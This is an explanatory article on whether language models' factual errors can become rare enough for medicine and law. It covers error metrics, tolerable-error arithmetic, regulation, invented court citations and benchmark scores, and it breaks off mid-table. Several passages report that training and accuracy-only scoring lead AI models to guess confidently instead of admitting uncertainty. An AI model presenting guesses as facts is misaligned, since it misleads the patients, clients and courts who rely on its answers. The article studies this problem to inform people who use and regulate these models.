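# Can Language Models Become Factually Reliable Enough for High-Stakes Uses?

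## Factual errors in language models and the two positions on whether they will persist

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them, and people ask them medical, legal and financial questions every day. Many of the answers are right, but some are false, and the false ones are usually written as fluently and confidently as the true ones. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

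A plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* objects that the word makes models look deranged when they are guessing, as a student does on an exam question he can't answer.

Most hallucinations do no damage, because someone notices them or because nothing important depends on them. The harm comes from undetected errors, which are false statements that someone relies on after they pass every check. A high-stakes use is one in which a single undetected error can cause serious harm to health, liberty, money or safety. Researchers and critics disagree about whether hallucinations can become rare enough for such uses or whether the way the models are built rules that out.

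### How training leaves room for false statements

A model starts as a large collection of numbers, its weights, set at random. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer feeds it text and has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). When the prediction is wrong, the computer adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

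Good prediction is still a kind of guessing. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "my friend Mr." The next word is clearly a surname, but there is no way to tell which one, so "Smith" is about the best guess.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text also carries no labels marking statements as true or false. The model sees only examples of fluent language, which are enough to learn spelling, because it follows patterns, but not facts that follow none. OpenAI compares the task to sorting pet photographs. With enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will teach it to identify each animal's birthday. Models still mostly get facts right when they appear often in the training text, such as Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries. When a fact appears only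 once, the model often gives a plausible but wrong answer.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies and on tasks with known solutions. This second stage does reduce hallucination. It works by adjusting the same weights, though, and installs no table of facts for the model to consult. It can also reward guessing. In a talk, Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explains that current evaluations give "I don't know" the same penalty as an error, so a model loses nothing by guessing and will sometimes be lucky. (Santosh Vempala, of Georgia Tech, is one of Kalai's co-authors.)

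Many products now add a step that training lacks, called grounding, which supplies the model with documents or search results to answer from. The model still generates its reply token by token, so it can misreport what a document says even when given the right one.

### Kinds of error

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, collects examples of their factual errors. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (May 2025), he examined an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer, who played the bassist Derek Smalls in *This Is Spinal Tap*. The biography called the character David Stanhill, a name Marcus could not trace to anyone. The name is an invented fact, like the fake case citations that turn up in legal briefs.

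Misreading a source is a separate problem, because the model had the correct information available. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a 2025 BBC study in which chatbots answered questions about the news. About a fifth of the responses introduced factual mistakes, and about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles had been altered or made up. The quotation figure combines misread sources (altered quotations) with invented facts (made-up quotations). Separate figures would be more useful for choosing a remedy, because better documents help with gaps in the model's memory but do much less to prevent misreading.

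The Shearer biography also left out that he co-wrote the film. An omission isn't a hallucination under the definition above, since every sentence on the page may be true, so a count of false statements won't include it. But an omission can do just as much harm as a false statement, for example when a drug summary leaves out a dangerous interaction.

Models also state outdated facts, which were true when the training text was written but no longer are. A model that presents one as current is hallucinating in the sense used here, but the cause is the age of the text and the remedy is newer text. This is easy to miss in testing. In *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues published in November 2025, fewer than 2% of the questions had answers that first became public that year.

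### One set of results, several error rates

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and on the other 30 it abstains. An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. All the figures in this table describe that one performance:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
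| Wrong answers out of all questions | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Coverage: share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Error rate among answers: wrong answers out of all answers given | 10 ÷ 70 | 14% |
| Guess rate: wrong answers out of all questions not answered correctly | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 10%, and a critic could truthfully quote the 25%. For someone who acts on the answers, the 14% matters most, together with the coverage, from which they can work out how often they will get no answer.

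The guess rate is easy to misread because the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and colleagues work, publishes it as the "hallucination rate". It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one. A model can therefore have a higher guess rate than another model but a smaller share of false answers. A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong and never abstains has a guess rate of 100%, but only 5% of its answers are false. A model with 20 right answers, 8 wrong answers and 72 abstentions has a guess rate of 10%, but 29% of its answers are false.

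The firm's benchmark is a closed-book test, meaning the model answers from memory, without search or documents. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and the model is instructed to answer only if it is confident. Scores from such a test do not apply to a product that uses search.

OpenAI's own figures show how much the choice of measure matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, the older model o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy would favor o4-mini, which almost never abstains. But its guess rate (wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions) was 99%, against 33% for the newer model, and 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 54%. Neither model is close to usable from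 memory on questions this hard.

Whether a model should withhold an answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being very accurate or useful, for example if it reports 50% confidence in every answer and is right half the time.

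The confidence threshold is the probability of being right above which answering is better than abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, and 90% if it loses nine times as many. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets *L* at zero, so answering is better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

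### The two positions

Kalai and colleagues think errors can be made much rarer. They treat hallucination as a product of training objectives and scoring "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency", and people can change both. They propose changing the mainstream tests so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer, which would stop developers from selecting models that guess when uncertain. Three of the four authors did this work at OpenAI, which sells language models, so they have an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. According to OpenAI's summary, accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Vempala goes further and sees no reason, in principle, why later training could not reduce hallucination to zero.

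A model can in principle avoid hallucinating by abstaining. As Vempala himself remarks, one that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. But a hospital or law firm wants a model that answers enough questions to be useful, with a low error rate among those answers. The possibility of abstaining does not by itself establish how many questions the model would still answer.

Marcus argues that the design of language models keeps them from becoming factually reliable. In his account, a model mimics what people say in various contexts and never checks it. It has no database of records and no world model, an internal representation of the things its words refer to. He attributes the mistakes in the Shearer biography, which also called this Los Angeles native British, to the model filling in blanks with words that often appear together, as "British" does with words for actors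 and comedians. Hoffmann's interview with him, *'Not on the Best Path'*, traces his view back to 1998, when he trained small neural networks to reproduce even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. He concluded that such networks do well close to their training data and break down far from it, and he thinks the same is true of today's much larger ones. Marcus's *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* extends the point to medicine, where unusual cases never run out.

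Marcus writes that language models "on their own" may never check facts reliably, but he isn't ruling out reliable machines, since he wants to combine neural networks with older, rule-based AI. His latest wording is softer. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still faults the models' reliability but acknowledges an argument that things are improving. He questions whether they will improve fast enough to justify the money invested, which is a separate issue from whether their design prevents reliability.

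Others on this side argue from what the models were designed to do. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz told Stokel-Walker that AI gets things wrong "because it wasn't designed to get it right", and a guide from the Illinois Tech library quotes the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater making a similar argument. This explains why errors happen but gives little indication of how often. For example, the models rarely get a capital city wrong, even though nobody designed a lookup table of capitals into them.

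The two sides agree more than they appear to. Kalai and colleagues accept that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database does. The main disagreement is over whether a model can distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. Marcus thinks the models' grasp of their own output is too superficial for that. OpenAI replies that a model needs much less computation to recognize its limits than to answer correctly, and that this can even be easier for a small model, since one that has no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has a little must work out how far to trust it. Experiments can settle this disagreement, but some of the dispute is only about whether a model joined to a search engine and a fact-checking program still counts as "a language model", which experiments can't settle.

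A third group thinks the question has no general answer. Errors that worry a hospital may not bother an advertising agency. The president of Jasper AI, which sells writing software to marketers, told Fortune (2023) that his customers found hallucinations "an added bonus" because they supplied ideas. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point by comparing a made-up acronym with a made-up elevator capacity. It also matters whether someone can check the answer before it does harm. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, but a patient at home has no quick way to test a dosage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organizations, more than capabilities, will determine how fast AI changes society. Applied to factual errors, their argument implies that preventing harm depends largely on the procedures around the model. Even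 Marcus leaves room for such safeguards. He wrote his essay on driverless cars aboard a 747 with the autopilot on, and was content because there was also a crew.

### Three claims that people run together

In its weakest sense, "hallucinations are inevitable" means that errors will never reach zero. Mathematicians have proved versions of this claim. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that any model must fail on infinitely many inputs, but prove that with good enough data and algorithms, the probability of meeting one of those inputs can be made as small as one likes. They complain that writers have used the inevitability result to argue that hallucinations "can't be stopped". The Illinois Tech guide is more careful, calling hallucinations inevitable but adding that they may become less frequent.

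Another claim is that even if errors become rare enough, nobody will be able to show it. Kalai and colleagues admit that hallucination is hard to define and measure when a response contains several vague claims, and they avoid the problem by working with an abstract set of errors. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* finds no widely accepted metric or dataset that captures the whole phenomenon. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, complains that models' answers come without error bars. Errors also become harder to measure as they become rarer. If a model errs once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 will find no errors about nine times in ten. Everyday use won't necessarily reveal the remaining errors, because they tend to be convincing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes users accepting plausible citations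 and mostly correct summaries without noticing the mistakes, which therefore go uncounted.

People deciding whether to use a model most need to know whether errors will become rare enough for their purpose. That errors will never reach zero does not imply that they will never become rare enough. Judging whether they will requires an acceptable error rate, which neither OpenAI nor Marcus gives. A marketing firm would be happy with one false answer in a thousand, but at that rate a hospital pharmacy that asked the same model 3,000 questions a day would get about three false answers daily.

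## Setting the error rate that a high-stakes use can tolerate

Three false answers a day in a hospital pharmacy could kill someone or do nothing at all, depending on what they are about and whether a pharmacist catches them. To set a tolerable error rate, the hospital has to follow a false answer from the model to the patient. Four numbers are enough for a first estimate:

expected harm per year = *N* × *e* × *m* × *h*

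Here *N* is the number of answers that people use in a year, *e* is the error rate among answers, *m* is the share of errors that checks miss, and *h* is the share of missed errors that do harm.

Suppose a hospital's staff use a model to write 100,000 record summaries a year, and 2% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. If doctors miss 10% of those, 200 errors go undetected, and if 5% of these do harm, they harm 10 patients a year. If 0.1% of summaries were wrong and everything else stayed the same, undetected errors would harm one patient every two years.

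The formula can also give the highest error rate a hospital can tolerate. If the hospital will accept at most one harmed patient a year, that rate is 1 ÷ (100,000 × 0.10 × 0.05), or 0.2%. If nobody checks the summaries, *m* is 1 and the tolerable rate drops to 0.02%. So a model that is reliable enough for a hospital where doctors check its summaries may make ten times too many errors for patients who use it alone at home.

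A real hospital would find *m* and *h* the hardest numbers to estimate, and they can change when the model changes. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.1%, but doctors who now rarely see a mistake start to skim and miss 40% of errors instead of 10%. The hospital then harms two patients a year instead of ten, a fivefold improvement from a model that is twenty times more accurate.

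The error rate also depends on what counts as one answer. If each summary contains 20 statements, and each statement has an independent 0.1% chance of being false, about 2% of summaries will contain at least one false statement. A vendor could therefore advertise an error rate of 0.1% per statement while a hospital using the same model finds a rate of 2% per summary.

A single average for *h* can mislead as well. Suppose one summary in 1,000 gets an allergy or a dose wrong, and half of these errors hurt someone if the doctor misses them. These 100 errors would harm five patients a year, half of the hospital's total, though they make up only a twentieth of its errors. It is better to estimate the harm separately for each kind of error, including omissions, and add up the results.

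### How much harm to accept

Deciding whether one harmed patient a year is acceptable requires a standard as well as this arithmetic. A common proposal is that a model should do at least as well as the professional whose work it takes over.

Professionals make a lot of mistakes. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined three studies of American patients and estimated that about 5% of adult outpatients, some 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error each year, and that about half of these errors could do harm. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2022) estimated that doctors get the diagnosis wrong in 5.7% of visits, and that about 0.3% of visits end in death or permanent disability as a result. Emergency physicians' organizations disputed the emergency figures, which rest largely on a few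 small studies from outside the United States.

Evidence on lawyers is thinner. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied a legal team searching about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found three quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found about a fifth. In 2018 LawGeex, which sells contract-review software, asked 20 lawyers to spot the legal issues in five confidentiality agreements. The lawyers scored 85% on average, and the company's own program scored 94%. Neither study counted invented cases, which lawyers working from real law reports would rarely produce.

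The argument for the professional standard is that a stricter one harms patients and clients. If a model would make half as many errors as a hospital's doctors, patients are exposed to the doctors' extra errors while the hospital waits for a perfect model. And someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no realistic alternative to a chatbot.

But matching the average professional isn't always enough. A model sold to a thousand hospitals can repeat the same mistake in all of them, affecting far more patients than one doctor's bad habit would. The baseline also has to come from the task the model will do. If a hospital used the 0.3% from emergency diagnosis as its limit on harm from record summaries, the 10% and 5% assumed above would allow errors in 60% of the summaries, far more than the hospital would accept from a clerk.

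Aviation regulators set a much lower limit. In a large airliner, each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. According to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, regulators derived this figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them. They accept more frequent failures where the consequences are milder.

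Here is what each standard would mean for the invented hospital, keeping the assumptions that doctors miss 10% of errors and that 5% of missed errors do harm:

| Accepted harm | Patients harmed per 100,000 summaries | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm in 0.3% of cases, as in emergency diagnosis | 300 | 60% |
| One patient a year | 1 | 0.2% |
| One patient in ten years | 0.1 | 0.02% |
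| One in ten million, as for all of an airliner's systems together | 0.01 | 0.002% |
| One in a billion, as for a single failure condition | 0.0001 | 0.00002% |

The aviation rows treat a summary like a flight hour, which is arbitrary, but no sensible conversion would close a gap this wide. The gap exists partly because a crash can kill hundreds of people at once, and partly because the figures count different things. The medical figures describe how doctors actually perform with patients who are already ill and often hard to diagnose, while the aviation figure is a design target that counts only the catastrophes that remain after every backup has failed. A component that fails once in 30,000 hours can still meet that target if a catastrophe would also require an independent backup with the same failure rate to fail in the same hour (1/30,000 × 1/30,000 is about one in a billion). A second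 copy of the same language model would be a poor backup, because it would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Engineers don't hold a single part to the aviation standard, so it makes little sense to hold a model alone to it. For most medical and legal work, the professional standard seems the more reasonable minimum, if someone has measured it on the same task and counted serious errors separately. A standard closer to aviation's makes sense where one undetected error could injure many people, for example in a dosing table that a hospital network copies.

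### What regulators require

Legislators have mostly avoided setting a numerical limit on errors. *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and to declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. According to *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

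An advantage of tying the duty to the state of the art is that the duty tightens as models improve. But the best available system may still be too unreliable for a particular hospital, so a buyer can't treat compliance as proof that a system is safe enough. The declared figures will help only if they cover what the buyer needs to know. If a provider declares only that a system answers 95% of test questions correctly, the hospital still doesn't know how often the system is wrong about the hospital's own records, or how many of the other 5% were errors and how many were abstentions.

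The duty does not apply yet either. It was due to cover stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that assess compliance. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

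In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software according to its intended use and risk, and sets no single error limit for all devices. Many devices reach the market after their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which is close to requiring that a product be as good as what it replaces. Generative AI fits this approach badly because it can respond to an open-ended range of requests and there may be no earlier device to compare it with. In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and how to monitor them afterwards.

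The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for doctors from device regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. In terms of the formula, Congress was counting on a low *m*.

### Invented citations in court filings

Courts tolerate almost no citations of invented cases. A lawyer who cites a case is telling the judge that it exists, and one invented case can be enough for a penalty. In 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example, wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Nadia Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The two lawyers had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT made up. When the court asked for copies, they supplied some that ChatGPT had also written.

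Even a very low error rate is a problem in high-stakes uses. Suppose a firm files 500 briefs a year with 30 citations each, and its model invents one citation in 1,000. If nobody checks, about 3% of the briefs, or 15 a year, will contain at least one invented case. For the firm to file only one invented citation in ten years, the model could invent no more than one in 150,000. The firm could far more easily look up every case before filing.

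In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), attorneys Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds represented three people whose asylum applications an immigration judge had denied. Their opening brief cited two cases that don't exist, *Eduardo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder*, with volume and page numbers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Counsel, We're Having a Hard Time Believing That* (2025) reproduces the court's finding that Sethi had also twice attributed quotations to real opinions that do not contain them.

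The attorneys blamed typographical errors and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that they eventually admitted it was "probable" that their brief writers had used AI without permission, and admitted that they had not checked the citations themselves. The court found that they had "knowingly or recklessly made false statements" at every later step, including oral argument. On 3 June 2026 it ordered each to pay $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months.

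Their clients, though, had already won. The judges had granted the petition in November 2025, according to the court's order, republished by FindLaw. An invented citation can therefore seriously harm a lawyer without doing the client lasting damage, so a firm applying the formula has to decide whose harm to count. The penalty also reflected how the lawyers handled the mistake. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been warranted if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first moved to correct the brief. Other judges have been harsher. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the judge removed all four lawyers from the case after both sides filed invented citations, according to the law firm Steptoe.

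### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited list of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports that the list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

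However, the total can only go up, and new cases have become less frequent lately. Robert reports 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, is less optimistic. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), he writes that in February 2025, when he knew of only two or three cases, he expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, and that he "was proved wrong".

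Part of the recent fall may be due to the delay before Charlotin finds cases. His total was 2,184 on 10 October, so he added 150 cases in the next six weeks. He had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, which means at least some of the additions were older decisions. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as he finds more.

Even a complete list would not show how often models invent citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, along with a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. Each case was therefore listed only after someone used a model, the model made an error, the person filing missed it, and a court noticed it and wrote about it. If lawyers start checking their citations or judges get tired of writing about the problem, the count falls even if the models are no better.

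The number of filings that people prepare with AI is also missing, and it is almost certainly growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. That figure is rough, because signs of use are not proof. If courts caught invented citations in 100 of 10,000 AI-assisted filings one year and in 250 of 50,000 the next, the count would more than double even though the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%.

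Charlotin's list is also a poor basis for comparing lawyers with other people, or one model with another. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Nobody can say which group is more careless without knowing how many filings each prepared with AI. For most of the lawyers' entries, the record doesn't identify the tool either. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that federal courts report their AI-related sanctions. That would make the count more complete but would not provide the number of AI-assisted filings.

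Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because researchers can check every reference in a large collection, including those nobody complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. That is 0.13% of all 111 million, but the collection also covers other years, so the share for 2025 must be higher. Even that share is not a model's error rate, because the references include many that people wrote without AI and leave out invented ones that authors caught before posting their papers.

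## Measuring how often models are wrong now, and whether larger models err less

A test with a fixed list of questions lets us calculate an error rate, which court records don't because they don't show how many answers the models gave in total. The most useful such test at the moment is AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test that Artificial Analysis runs on new models. Scores have improved a great deal in a year, but only part of the improvement seems to come from larger models.

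### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build an agent, a program that works through a task in several steps. The agent writes the questions by taking facts from authoritative publications and asking for short, exact answers. It then rewrites or drops ambiguous questions. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to a Privy Council case from 2020, because many cases would have fitted the original wording. It dropped a question about the output of a copper mine. The designers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, so they tested each one on models from several companies to make sure it was hard enough.

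A second model compares each reply with the answer key. The key has 24.8 for a question about the heating value of coal coke, so the grading model should count "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the first model replies that it isn't certain, that counts as an abstention.

The main result is a net score:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Partially correct replies and abstentions score zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the scoring favors answering over abstaining when confidence exceeds 50%, which is a low threshold for medicine or law.

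When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. It got 36% of the questions right, which with that score implies that it got about 31% wrong, so nearly half of the answers it gave were false. GPT-5 got slightly more right (39%), but its guess rate of 81% implies that it got about 49% of all questions wrong.

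Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 on 27 October, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its methodology page, the firm removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy to distinguish between models, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Most models score lower on the new version without having become worse, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 42 to 46.

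### Current scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At its maximum effort setting, it got 79% of the questions right and had a net score (percent right minus percent wrong) of 67, so it got 12% wrong. It answered about 91% of the questions, and about 13% of its answers were wrong. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to 57% (12 ÷ 21).

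Gemini 4 Argon abstains far more often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Argon has a guess rate of 4% and an accuracy ten points below the 58% of Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model. Argon therefore got 48% of the questions right and about 2% wrong. It answered only half the questions, and about 4% of those answers were false.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a guess rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and its accuracy is second only to Fable's. That puts its accuracy below 79% but above that of Claude Opus 5.5, which is about 65%, judging by Opus's net score of 48 and guess rate of 50%. This means GPT-6.2 Astra got between 12% and 20% of all questions wrong.

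| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | 12% | 91% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 65–79% | 12–20% | 86–91% | 14–24% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

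Most of the figures for wrong answers, coverage and errors among answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they could be off by about a point. They also count partially correct replies as abstentions.

Fable does best on accuracy and the net score, while Argon does best on the guess rate and on errors among answers. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers should be penalized. The net score subtracts one point for each. If it subtracted *L* points, Fable would score 79 − 12*L*, Carbon about 58 − 4.6*L* and Argon about 48 − 2.1*L*. Of these three, Fable leads when *L* is below about 3, Carbon leads from there to about 4, and Argon leads above that. At nine points, which corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, Argon would score 29 and Fable −29, below the zero that a model would score by abstaining on every question.

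That comparison is a little unfair to Fable, because the test's instructions don't mention a nine-point penalty. A model that can estimate its chance of being right would abstain more often if its instructions included a heavy penalty for mistakes. But a hospital that installs Fable with no such instruction should expect the behavior in the table.

Even Argon's 4% is twenty times the 0.2% that the hypothetical hospital in the previous section could tolerate. But the gap doesn't show that Argon would fail there, because the hospital's model would work from the patient's record instead of answering an expert quiz from memory.

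### Why models miss rare facts

Models get common facts right more often than rare ones because each mention of a fact in the training text shifts the weights slightly toward reproducing it. An obscure court case may be mentioned only two or three times, and training on later text can easily undo those shifts, so models learn rare facts late in training or not at all.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size), got about 25% right on questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% on those with around 10,000. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of these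 documents, it did worse on the related questions, so the lower accuracy on rare facts isn't just because questions about them happen to be harder.

Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that, if the trend held, a model like BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on the rarest facts. That is about six million times BLOOM's size, and nobody has built a model close to that large.

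The main obstacle to learning obscure facts is probably that they appear too rarely in training, not that models lack space to store them. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. They estimated that at two bits, a model with seven billion parameters could hold more than the whole of English Wikipedia plus textbooks. Today's leading models are probably much larger (Jackson and colleagues mention that Elon Musk has put Grok 4 at three trillion parameters), so they have room for details such as an obscure court case.

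Both studies are now old, and later models have not followed the slow trend in the earlier one. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of a set of questions selected for difficulty, and it certainly doesn't have 10<sup>18</sup> parameters. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the questions are different, but developers have clearly found ways to teach models more facts than BLOOM learned in training.

### Accuracy rises with size, guessing does not

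Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish their size, so the direct evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. Among those, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but the guess rate did not reliably fall. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, got a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger Chinese model, because it guessed less. Some quite small Nvidia models also beat others of their size or larger.

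Very small models can have low guess rates. LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, and its guess rate of 8% is among the lowest that Artificial Analysis lists and a seventh of Fable's. But a low guess rate doesn't make its answers trustworthy, as an older result shows.

In the November 2025 tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a guess rate of only 26%, and Jackson and colleagues classed it among the more reliable models. But it got only 16% of the questions right. A 26% guess rate on the other 84% implies that it got about 22% of all the questions wrong, so about 58% of the answers it gave were false. About 56% of GPT-5's answers were false, with a guess rate of 81%. Haiku abstained much more often, which has some value, but a person given one of its answers had no more reason to believe it than one of GPT-5's.

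Changing how much a model reasons can change its guess rate, even if its size stays the same. Gemini 4 Carbon has a guess rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. This may be because longer reasoning more often produces a candidate answer, which the model then gives.

Something similar may have happened in the best-known case of a new model making more errors than an old one. In April 2025, OpenAI released two models trained to reason at length, o3 and o4-mini, and published their results on PersonQA, a closed-book test about public figures. Its earlier reasoning model, o1, got 47% right and 16% wrong. o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong, and the smaller o4-mini got 36% right and 48% wrong. The New York Times reported the following month that hallucinations were getting worse as AI became more powerful.

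OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones. The figures partly fit that explanation. If the remaining questions were abstentions, o3 declined to answer only 8% of the time, against 37% for o1, and its guess rate rose from about 30% to about 80%. But the error rate among answers also rose, from about 25% to 36%, which answering more often doesn't by itself explain. The extra questions o3 attempted were presumably ones it was less likely to get right. OpenAI said at the time that it needed more research to understand the cause.

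Google's recent models have gone the other way. The first version of AA-Omniscience covers three of them, so the comparison does not depend on the change of questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 53% | 41% | 94% | 44% | 88% |
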